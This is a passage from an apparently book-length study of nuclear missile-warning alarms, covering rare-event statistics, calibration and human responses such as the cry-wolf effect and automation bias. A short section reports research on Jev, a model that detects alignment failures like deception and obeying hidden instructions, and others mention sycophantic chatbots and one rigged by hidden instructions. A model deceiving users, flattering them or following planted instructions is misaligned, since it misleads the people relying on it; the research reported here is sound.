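The limits given so far for false-alarm rates come from a shortcut recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). If something has not happened in n cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its probability is no more than 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues credit the formula to the statistician James Hanley and advise using it when n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

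If the chance of a false alarm on any day is p, the chance of getting through n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. To show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms come less than once in 100,000 days, we need about 300,000 days without one, or about 820 years.

The result is an upper limit and not a best estimate, so, as Casey's case showed, it doesn't belong in Bayes' rule.

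### Proving extreme reliability

Engineers have had the same difficulty with software that must almost never fail. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a program meets this requirement.

If failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and we know nothing about the rate in advance, we get the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule. A period without failure then gives an even chance of another equally long. To have an even chance that a program will run for a billion hours without failure, we would need to have already watched it run without failure for that long, which is about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, even if the Soviet satellite system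 had produced no false alarms in its first nine months, it would have had only an even chance of nine more months without one.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from tests of a command and control system, during which engineers corrected a fault after each failure.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated time to next failure | Ratio |
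|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Testing finds faults that cause frequent failures sooner than faults that cause rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, so a clean record from before a software update is weaker evidence that the updated system is reliable.

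They also considered whether other evidence could replace the missing years:

- **Similar products.** If a development method has produced ten successful programs out of ten, Laplace's rule gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed. That is far from the required level, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. It could show that warning software never counts one missile twice, but not that the designers' description of sunlit clouds is complete.
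- **A combination of everything.** Each source adds some confidence, but the total is still nowhere near enough.

An assessor can conclude that a system is extremely reliable by starting with a strong belief that it is. To claim an even chance of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand, the assessor has to draw nearly all of the confidence from that initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers had no way to validate such high reliability for complex software. Some products did demonstrate very high reliability, because thousands of copies were in use and together built up many hours of operation. The US company Bell's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A country has only one national missile-warning system, so its engineers can't collect experience this way.

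### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after extreme events rewards people who always predict one. So if quiet days reward a system that never warns, scoring systems only on the disasters that did happen would instead reward one that always warns.

The simulation had 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a skilled forecaster knew and a larger random part. A second forecaster ignored all information and always predicted the average. A third, called the extremist, added 2.5 to every skilled forecast, more than twice the typical variation in the outcomes.

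| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, largest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. Even the best honest forecast looks too low when we select only the largest outcomes, as with the AI weather models judged only on record-breaking days.

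Real inquiries often examine forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A seismologist who expects to face a court only after an earthquake has a reason to warn before every tremor. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this incentive, noting that nobody evaluates the forecast as long as the predicted disaster doesn't come, and that the forecaster looks prescient if it does.

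*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* states that separating cases by outcome biases the evaluation. Žilinskas and colleagues separated cases this way for their flare model and reported a calibration error of 0.01 for quiet windows and 0.42 for windows that led to a strong flare. In the second group, the observed frequency is 100 percent by definition, so any forecast below 100 percent counts as an error. The 0.42 means only that the average forecast before a strong flare was about 58 percent. A perfectly calibrated model would also show this kind of error.

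Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting cases by what the forecaster said, and comparing forecasters over all cases with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The logarithmic score, for example, gives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Over 80 years without an attack, a daily forecast of 1 in 100,000 accumulates a total penalty of 0.29, while a daily forecast of zero accumulates none. If an attack then occurs, the first forecaster receives a penalty of 11.5 and the second an infinite one. The score therefore penalises false certainty about an unprecedented catastrophe only once the catastrophe has begun.

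### Testing the parts that can be tested

The simplest thing designers can test without waiting for the event is the false-alarm rate. The measured rate will apply in future only if quiet days in a crisis resemble the quiet days on record, the same assumption that conformal p-values require. Even then, it gives only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. It doesn't measure how likely the system is to detect a real event, since a system that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero.

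The cases recorded as quiet must also really have been quiet. It is obvious whether a missile attack has happened, but not whether a computer has been broken into. Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, applied a set of detection rules to memory snapshots from computers labelled free of malicious software. The labels came from the folders in which the snapshots were stored, and nobody had checked the machines. The rules flagged every snapshot. If the computers were all clean, the rules' false-alarm rate was 100 percent, but if they were all infected, the rate could not be calculated from these snapshots.

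Engineers can also test each link in the chain. A satellite has to detect a rocket's heat, software has to recognise it, a communication line has to carry the message, and an officer has to read it correctly. If each link passes 300 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 1 percent on each failure rate, and adding the limits gives 4 percent for the chain. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises this use of the rule because each added limit makes the total more pessimistic. If the links fail independently, the 1,200 tests together support a limit of about 1 percent for the whole chain, because a chain that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

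For this figure to hold in a real attack, each link has to work as well as it did in the tests, and the list of links has to be complete. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers usually take the list from the design, so it omits whatever the designers forgot. If there are backups, the figure also depends on an assumption about how often they fail together, because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another, even if separate teams wrote them. Suppose two programs each miss 1 percent of launches. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 1 launch in 10,000. If all the misses came from a difficult tenth of launches, of which each program independently missed 10 percent, both would miss 1 in 1,000.

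### Learning from smaller events

Smaller events of the same kind provide real data on the whole chain. Žilinskas and colleagues trained separate versions of their model for solar flares of different strengths, which shows what might carry over from common events to rare ones. Class M flares are at least ten times as strong as the weakest class C flares. The results are for forecasts 72 hours ahead.

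| Flares to forecast | Share of windows followed by one | Hit rate | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| C or stronger | 64% | 98% | 99% |
| M or stronger | 3% | 91% | 83% |
| M5 or stronger | 0.14% | 97% | 73% |

The hit rate stayed above 90 percent, but the share of alarms that were real fell from 99 to 73 percent. The M5 version also had a far lower false-alarm rate than the C version. With the C version's error rates, only about 9 percent of its alarms would have been real. Someone who had tested the system only on common flares might have guessed its hit rate for strong ones well, but would have greatly overestimated how likely an alarm was to be real.

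Even the hit rate carries over only if a large event produces its signal in the same way as a small one. This condition failed for the AI weather model that was trained without strong cyclones and could not extrapolate from weaker ones. Missile-warning engineers likewise have to extrapolate from single launches to hundreds at once, and they also have to assume that the attacker does nothing to hide the rockets.

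### Staging the event

Airports routinely test security screeners with software called threat image projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a bomb or another weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can then measure a screener's hit rate for bombs, even though the screener may never encounter a real one.

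The inserted pictures have to resemble the threats people would really bring, including new designs. If the editing leaves visible traces, screeners may learn to recognise inserted pictures and miss real bombs. The test also covers only how staff search the image, not what they do after finding something.

The proportion of inserted threats is artificial too. Suppose the software inserts a threat into 1 bag in 100, and a screener spots 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other bags. In 10,000 bags, the screener flags 80 inserted threats and 198 harmless bags, so 29 percent of the alarms are correct. If 1 bag in 100 million contained a real bomb, a bag flagged by the same screener would have about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of containing one. The likelihood ratio of 40 (80 percent divided by 2 percent) may carry over to real bags, but the 29 percent doesn't, because it depends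 on how often the software inserts threats.

Missile-warning engineers can simulate attacks in a similar way. Detecting 300 out of 300 simulated attacks would establish a hit rate of 99 percent, but only for attacks drawn from the same set of simulations. Littlewood and Strigini stress that tests predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. Nobody has a sample of real nuclear attacks to check whether the simulated ones are representative.

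Suppose the software detects 99 percent of simulated attacks. The engineers think there is an 80 percent chance that a real attack would resemble their simulations, and they expect the software to detect only half of attacks that don't. They should then expect an overall detection rate of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89 percent. Running a thousand more simulations of the same kind would make the 99 percent figure more certain but wouldn't change the other two estimates. It might be more informative to have people who did not design the system invent the attacks. All such tests must also be kept reliably separate from the live system, as the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979 showed.

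### Errors that cancel out in the average

A detector can also pass a calibration test on real events and still give misleading probabilities in each setting where people use it. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They asked it whether language models' responses showed alignment failures (unwanted behaviour such as deceiving the user or following instructions hidden in a document).

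They tested Jev with the same general form of question on 31 benchmarks, each a collection of cases with known answers. With all the cases pooled, Jev's calibration error was only 0.047. When the error was calculated separately for each benchmark, the median was 0.168. Some of that error is due to chance because the benchmarks are small, but chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model a median of only 0.074.

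Suppose a detector gives every case a 50 percent chance of failure. If 30 percent of the cases in one collection are failures and 70 percent are in another of the same size, the detector is perfectly calibrated on the two together but off by 20 percentage points on each.

Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, but its average probability typically missed a benchmark's true failure rate by 12.5 percentage points. Guo and colleagues could partly compensate for this error by using ten labelled cases to choose a new alarm threshold. A standard method that estimates the base rate from the scores, without labels, made detection worse.

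An unprecedented event is like a new benchmark with an unknown base rate and no labelled examples of failure. A supplier could truthfully advertise a calibration error below 5 percent over dozens of past applications, even if the detector's probabilities were far off in the new one. The detector's ranking of cases by confidence might hold up better. Jev's decisions were right 79 percent of the time overall and 93 percent of the time in the more confident half.

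### What a probability can claim about one event

Whether the new case belongs with the old ones depends partly on a philosophical question, which is what calibration is meant to describe. One answer is long-run frequency. Höltgen discusses a 1985 definition by the statistician Philip Dawid for endless sequences of forecasts and outcomes. Under this definition, a forecaster is calibrated if, in suitable selections from the sequence, the average forecast and the frequency of events become equal in the long run.

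On this view, a 70 percent alert can mean that 70 percent of such alarms would be real if the series continued forever. No finite record can disprove this, since any run of errors could be an unlucky start. A guarantee of long-run calibration can also be nearly useless for a first event. Some algorithms achieve calibration by adjusting their forecasts to past outcomes, but Höltgen notes that they often settle near the base rate. After decades without an attack, such an algorithm would forecast a probability close to zero, and missing one attack would not change its long-run average.

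Höltgen treats calibration as a property of a prediction method over a finite set of events. The method feeds selected features of a situation into a model, which produces a probability. That probability belongs to the method rather than the event, so two good methods can give different probabilities for the same event. Calibration is useful because it lets people estimate how many events to expect in a set, and so predict how well a policy will work over many similar decisions.

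Past calibration gives some reason to trust a method on new cases, and Höltgen makes this precise for samples from a larger set. If a method's forecasts are too high by an average of 20 percentage points over the whole set, at most about 1 in 10 samples of 200 cases will show an average error below 5 points. With 500 cases, that limit falls to about 1 in 250. The argument works only if the sample fairly represents the set, which is disputed for an unprecedented event.

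For a single alarm, this view supports a conditional claim: the figure comes from a method that was calibrated on certain cases, and there are stated reasons to think the current case belongs with them. Russian crews could make such a claim about a launch but not about an attack. Höltgen thinks calibration is too much to assume over a few grave decisions, and suggests that more risk aversion may be sensible there than in repeated, low-stakes decisions. When people have no method they trust, they face what Höltgen calls Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, which no single figure describes.

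A third position does not require calibration. Subjective Bayesians, in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. They require coherence, which means that the person's probabilities must obey the rules of probability. An officer can then say "1 percent" about an unprecedented event without a record of similar cases, meaning that 1 percent follows from the officer's prior and likelihood ratio. Colleagues can check the arithmetic and object if the officer also puts the chance of no attack at 90 percent. But another officer with a different prior can be equally coherent at 9 percent, and coherence gives no reason to prefer either figure.

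Höltgen shows that the rules of probability, which a coherent system follows, turn calibrated predictions for some events into calibrated predictions for related ones. Suppose launch reports with a stated probability of 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time, and the system gets the missile's direction right in 95 percent of those real launches. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 86 percent that there is a launch and that the reported direction is correct. Engineers can check that figure against past launches. They have no record of how often a missile flying towards the country turns out to be a nuclear attack, so that probability has to come from someone's judgement.

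## How operators act on alarms and stated probabilities

Operators have usually heard alarms before, and at a missile-warning centre every earlier alarm of a nuclear attack was false. Psychologists have measured how such experience changes the way people respond to an alarm. They have also studied cases in which people trust a machine that is wrong.

### After many false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to respond to an alarm with less fear, more slowly or not at all because earlier ones were false. In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Breznitz warned volunteers that they were about to get an electric shock. When he cancelled the shock and later announced another, they showed less fear the second time. In some experiments the warning came in three stages over three minutes, and the volunteers could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so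 acted right after the first stage.

False alarms can make people slower to act on an alarm even when it still frightens them. In the town of Carnation, an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. A resident told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that another siren would probably still give her a rush of panic, but she would wait to find out whether it was real.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the share of warnings that were true and measured how quickly people responded. Participants followed a target on a screen while responding to occasional warnings, and earned bonuses for doing both well. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when at least 39 percent of the warnings were true, and slow when only 25 percent were.

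Getty and colleagues considered these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer. A slow response to a doubtful alarm can be sensible, because responding has a cost too. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, responding is worthwhile when:

p × loss from ignoring a real event > (1 − p) × cost of responding to a false one

In the basic missile example, the probability p of a real attack is about 1 percent after an alarm, so responding is worthwhile if ignoring a real attack would be more than 99 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. That is surely true of waking a commander, but much harder to argue for launching missiles. A crew that has learned to take alarms calmly may therefore be behaving correctly, as long as it still takes the precautions that do little harm if the alarm is false.

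### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

Someone who knows only that 75 percent of alarms are true should normally treat them all alike. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students instead answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10 percent answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

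Operators who match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true make more errors than they need to. If 75 percent of alarms are true, an operator who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while one who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If 1 percent of alarms were true, an operator who matched that rate and had no other information would answer 1 alarm in 100 and miss 99 percent of the real events.

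Making an alarm seem more urgent may do little to change this. The alarms in the experiment had three levels of urgency, with different colours and sounds. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same design, found that the urgency level had a statistically significant but modest effect on how often students responded.

Manzey and colleagues found less matching. They had 56 students do quality control in a simulated chemical plant, where a red light meant that a container was probably faulty. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the red lights were correct. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw a table of the system's actual errors. By the second half of the experiment, 35 of the 56 were either answering at least 90 percent of the red lights or ignoring at least 90 percent of them.

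In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored nearly all of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The scoring made ignoring alarms the best strategy whenever more than half were false, because students lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless intervention. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many students were reluctant to ignore an alarm.

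### When people can check

In a second experiment with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a way to check each alarm. The check took about eight seconds and was always correct, but it took time away from another task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 percent of alarms were true, students checked most of them, and none ignored 90 percent or more.

Students made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms with the least trustworthy system but on only 87 percent with the most trustworthy one, because they often acted on its alarms without checking. They tolerated a 10 percent risk of intervening needlessly but not a 10 percent risk of missing a fault, even though the penalties were equal.

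Checking reduced the work students completed in the other task. In the three groups with the least trustworthy alarms, they completed an average of about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment, with 60 students, made the check take about 14 seconds, but most still used it. A fourth experiment gave students an additional task, which did change how they responded to alarms.

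The American crews of 1979 and 1980 had displays for individual sensors, so they could check an alarm, as some of the students could. An officer still waiting for radars to confirm a satellite alarm is more like the students in the first experiment, many of whom ignored doubtful alarms.

### Tornado warnings

Evidence from real warnings to the public is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023), a briefing that cites both papers, concludes that warnings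 become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in the southeastern United States. The share of a county's tornado warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action, and it was unrelated to what residents believed that share to be. Surprisingly, residents who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Counties also differ in housing and in how often tornadoes strike, so none of these studies isolates the effect of false alarms as well as an experiment could.

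A single false alarm can also weaken trust in the message that cancels it. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, anxiety expressed on Twitter rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes until the correction 38 minutes later, UCI News reports. The anxiety persisted after officials posted that there was no missile, and some people didn't know whether to believe them.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system informs people both when it sounds and when it is silent. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, suggested treating trust in the alarm separately from trust in the silence. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is staying at ease when it is silent. If the two are independent, false alarms should damage only compliance, and missed events should damage only reliance.

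Participants in Meyer's experiment partly adjusted to how trustworthy the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. The worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the other information participants were using. The same could happen with displays that merge an alarm with sensor readings.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that compliance and reliance are not fully separate. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. Aids that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, while aids that gave false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more. A plausible reason is that people who stop believing the alarms start watching the gauges themselves, even when no alarm is sounding.

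Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they had not designed their experiments to test this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied warnings about nearby aircraft on a cockpit display and concluded that missed events did more harm than false alarms. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. The best balance probably depends on how much attention each kind of error takes from other work.

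People can adjust how much they rely on an alarm only if they find out about its misses. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked noticeably more green lights when 93 percent of them were correct than when 98 percent were. A missile-warning crew gets no such feedback, because on days without an attack, silence is correct even if the detector is disconnected.

### Believing the machine

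Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports instead of checking it against other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) demonstrated it with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid took that action 65 percent of the time.

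Professional training does not prevent the error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulator. During one flight, a message falsely reported an engine fire while all the other instruments showed a normal engine. Every pilot who got the message shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. If colleagues ask an operator what else the instruments showed, such a false memory could make one alarm seem like two pieces of evidence.

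Language models can explain a wrong answer fluently, which adds a new form of the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions determined whether the chatbot answered correctly. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were right 25 percentage points more often when it was correct and 15 points less often when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when they had adopted a wrong answer. Feedback and payment for correct answers weakened the pattern but did not remove it. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* relates this "cognitive surrender" to the Pentagon's rapid adoption of language models.

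Defense One also describes a 2026 experiment at Princeton on chatbots that tend to agree with their users. Participants tried to work out the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Talking to an ordinary chatbot made them more confident without bringing them closer to the answer, much as if they had seen only examples that fitted their first guess. A chatbot could have the same effect on an analyst who already suspects that a ship is carrying nuclear components.

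People also overrate language models' accuracy in general. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates were too high on average, and longer explanations raised them further even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the uncertainty implied by the model's internal probabilities, participants' estimates became more accurate.

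Whether operators disbelieve alarms or defer to them tends to depend on their experience. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, an officer who works 300 shifts has a 74 percent chance of never seeing one. An officer who never sees one has watched a system that was right every day, and that kind of experience encouraged deference in the simulators. NORAD's officers in 1979 held a call about a possible threat roughly every five days, so they had far more practice at disbelieving alarms.

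### Missing what is rare

Rarity also affects people who search without an alarm. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated luggage X-rays.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools that observers missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

This is the low-prevalence effect. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before reporting a target. This is reasonable to some extent, for the same reason that a low prior makes an alarm less credible. It becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false report.

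Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that observers miss rare targets more often than common ones because they fall into a rhythm of pressing "no" and often notice the mistake an instant too late. When observers could correct their last answer, most of this difference disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that the difference persisted in harder searches even when observers could correct themselves.

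The effect also appears in professional work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added test mammograms to radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers, compared with about 12 percent in a test session where half of the mammograms showed cancer.

For an officer who supervises a reliable warning system, the rare target is a system error. The experiments suggest that the officer will get worse at spotting these errors as they become less common. If a software improvement halves the number of false alarms but makes officers twice as likely to accept each remaining one, they will accept as many false alarms as before.

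### Alarms with more than two levels

An alarm that is either on or off gives the same warning for a barely suspicious signal as for an overwhelming one. *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988) tested alarms that also indicated how likely the event was. Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. An automated monitor estimated the likelihood of a signal and reported it through colours or synthetic speech. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload.

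Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with simple ones, with and without a way to check them. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more often, and did better with them on both the alarm task and a second task. Being able to check alarms improved decisions with either system, but with simple alarms, checking worsened performance on the second task. People with graded alarms could save their checks for the doubtful cases.

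Not everyone found a clear benefit. Wickens and Colcombe wrote that the advantages of such alarms still needed more research.

Graded alarms help by separating the alarms that are more likely to be real from those that are less likely. Suppose 100 alarms include 30 real faults. With a single alarm level, each alarm is 30 percent likely to be real. A graded system might label 25 of them "warning", of which 20 are real, and the other 75 "caution", of which 10 are real. An operator can then act on the warnings at once and check the cautions. Operators learn how much to trust each grade by seeing how often it is right. No grade has ever been right about an unprecedented event, so experience can't teach operators to trust a "warning" of one more than a "caution".

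### Whether a probability helps

Forecasters can also give the probability itself. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads. If the temperature fell below freezing, leaving the roads untreated cost them much more than salting. Everyone saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Some groups got more false alarms than others, and some participants also saw the probability of freezing.

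Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability improved both decisions and compliance with the advice, probably because a warm night looks like a mistake after a plain frost warning but not after a forecast of a 30 percent chance of frost. Outside the laboratory, compliance depends on more than trust. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) notes that people urged to evacuate also worry about travel costs, dangerous roads and looting.

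*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-calibrated probabilities help people more, using a neural network that predicted rain in Australia. The original network was overconfident, with a calibration error of 8.9 percentage points. A standard correction that adjusts scores to match observed frequencies reduced the error to 0.8 points. Each of five versions went to 30 people, who saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. After each forecast, they learned whether it had rained.

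The researchers measured how closely people's decisions followed the stated probabilities. Calibration alone made almost no difference. In a second experiment, 175 people decided whether to approve loans, and their decisions followed the calibrated probabilities slightly less closely than the original ones. Ratings of trust in the model didn't differ significantly either, except that people trusted a version with random outcomes less.

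Earlier studies that Nizri and colleagues review were also discouraging:

- Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's confidence in each prediction had little effect on trust, while its stated and observed accuracy had more.
- Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing confidence helped people judge when to trust a model but was not enough to improve their joint decisions with it.
- Barbosa and colleagues (2022) found no significant improvement from showing probabilities for ambiguous pictures of animals, and in some cases more scepticism.
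- Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people made more accurate final decisions when a model exaggerated its confidence, because they were more willing to take its advice.

Calibration could still be useful despite these results. An experiment with 30 or 35 people per version can easily miss a modest effect. The original networks were also fairly well calibrated, off by less than 10 percentage points on average. A missile alert that shows 99.9 percent when the true probability is 1 percent would need a much larger correction than any tested in these experiments.

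Nizri and colleagues did get an effect when they adjusted the figures for how people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. One common formula for the weight is:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value that other researchers had estimated for Americans, the formula gives these weights:

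| Stated probability | Weight in a decision |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% |

The adjusted display compensates in advance for the distortion. To make people act as if the probability were 1 percent, it would show about 0.16 percent. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the adjusted figures more closely than they followed the calibrated ones.

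This would be risky for missile warning. A displayed 0.16 percent would no longer be a calibrated probability, and an officer who combined it with other evidence using Bayes' rule would get the wrong answer. If the officer passed it on to a commander who knew about the adjustment, the two would read the same number differently. The value of γ varies between people and situations. People's decisions also followed the adjusted figures less closely when the outcomes they saw were random, which suggests that the benefit depended on feedback, and operators would have no such feedback for an unprecedented event.

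### The same figures in a different comparison

Even accurate figures can lead to different decisions depending on what people see beside them. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) illustrates this with a survey of 2,957 American adults, reported in full in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win on the ground. They could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city, which in most versions would prevent all further American deaths.

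Half of the participants first considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half considered one that would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again with both strikes as options.

| First offered | Chose the strike at first | Chose either strike later | Chose the 2-million strike later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike killing 100,000 | 31.6% | 32.2% | 4.0% |
| A strike killing 2 million | 27.6% | 40.0% | 5.1% |

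Initial support was only four percentage points lower for a strike that would kill twenty times as many people. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. When participants could compare the strikes directly, few chose the larger one. But in the group that had seen the larger strike first, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain".

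The rise to 40 percent that Slovic and Lin describe happened only in that group. The researchers had expected the comparison to make the smaller strike more attractive in the other group too, but overall support for it there barely changed. Some participants switched to the smaller strike, while others left it for the larger one or went back to the ground war. The order in which people saw the options therefore mattered, as well as the comparison.

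Numbing wasn't complete either. When the war was expected to kill 40,000 Americans, 50 percent supported the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 people, and 36 percent supported the larger one, which would kill 2 million. Participants seem to have compared the American deaths with the deaths from the strike, and 40,000 is a much larger share of 100,000 than of 2 million.

The survey was about death tolls and included no uncertain alarms, so it is only indirect evidence about how operators respond to stated probabilities. But the same mechanism could apply there. An officer who has just seen an alert at 90 percent may find the next one, at 30 percent, reassuring, even though 30 percent would be an extraordinarily high probability of nuclear war.

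### From students to a duty officer

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online, who made dozens or hundreds of decisions for small payments, such as the bonus of up to 8 euros offered to students in the first chemical-plant experiment. A duty officer has years of training and procedures to follow, and may face only one alarm that seems real. Some of the findings are likely to apply to duty officers better than others.

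Probability matching applies least well to a missile-warning officer, because it describes how people divide their responses over many alarms, and an officer can't respond 1 percent of the time to a single alarm. The cry-wolf effect is more relevant because it depends on earlier alarms, and the officer may have seen many of those. Automation bias and the low-prevalence effect are the best supported, and researchers have also found them in pilots and radiologists. But pilots and radiologists practise constantly on real flights and real patients, so they get feedback that a missile-warning officer never will.

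Officers don't work alone. At NORAD, several command posts compared what they saw before they judged an alarm false. But adding people doesn't guarantee a better judgement. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) found in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* that two-pilot crews were about as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone. The command posts' separate displays may have helped NORAD more than the extra people did.

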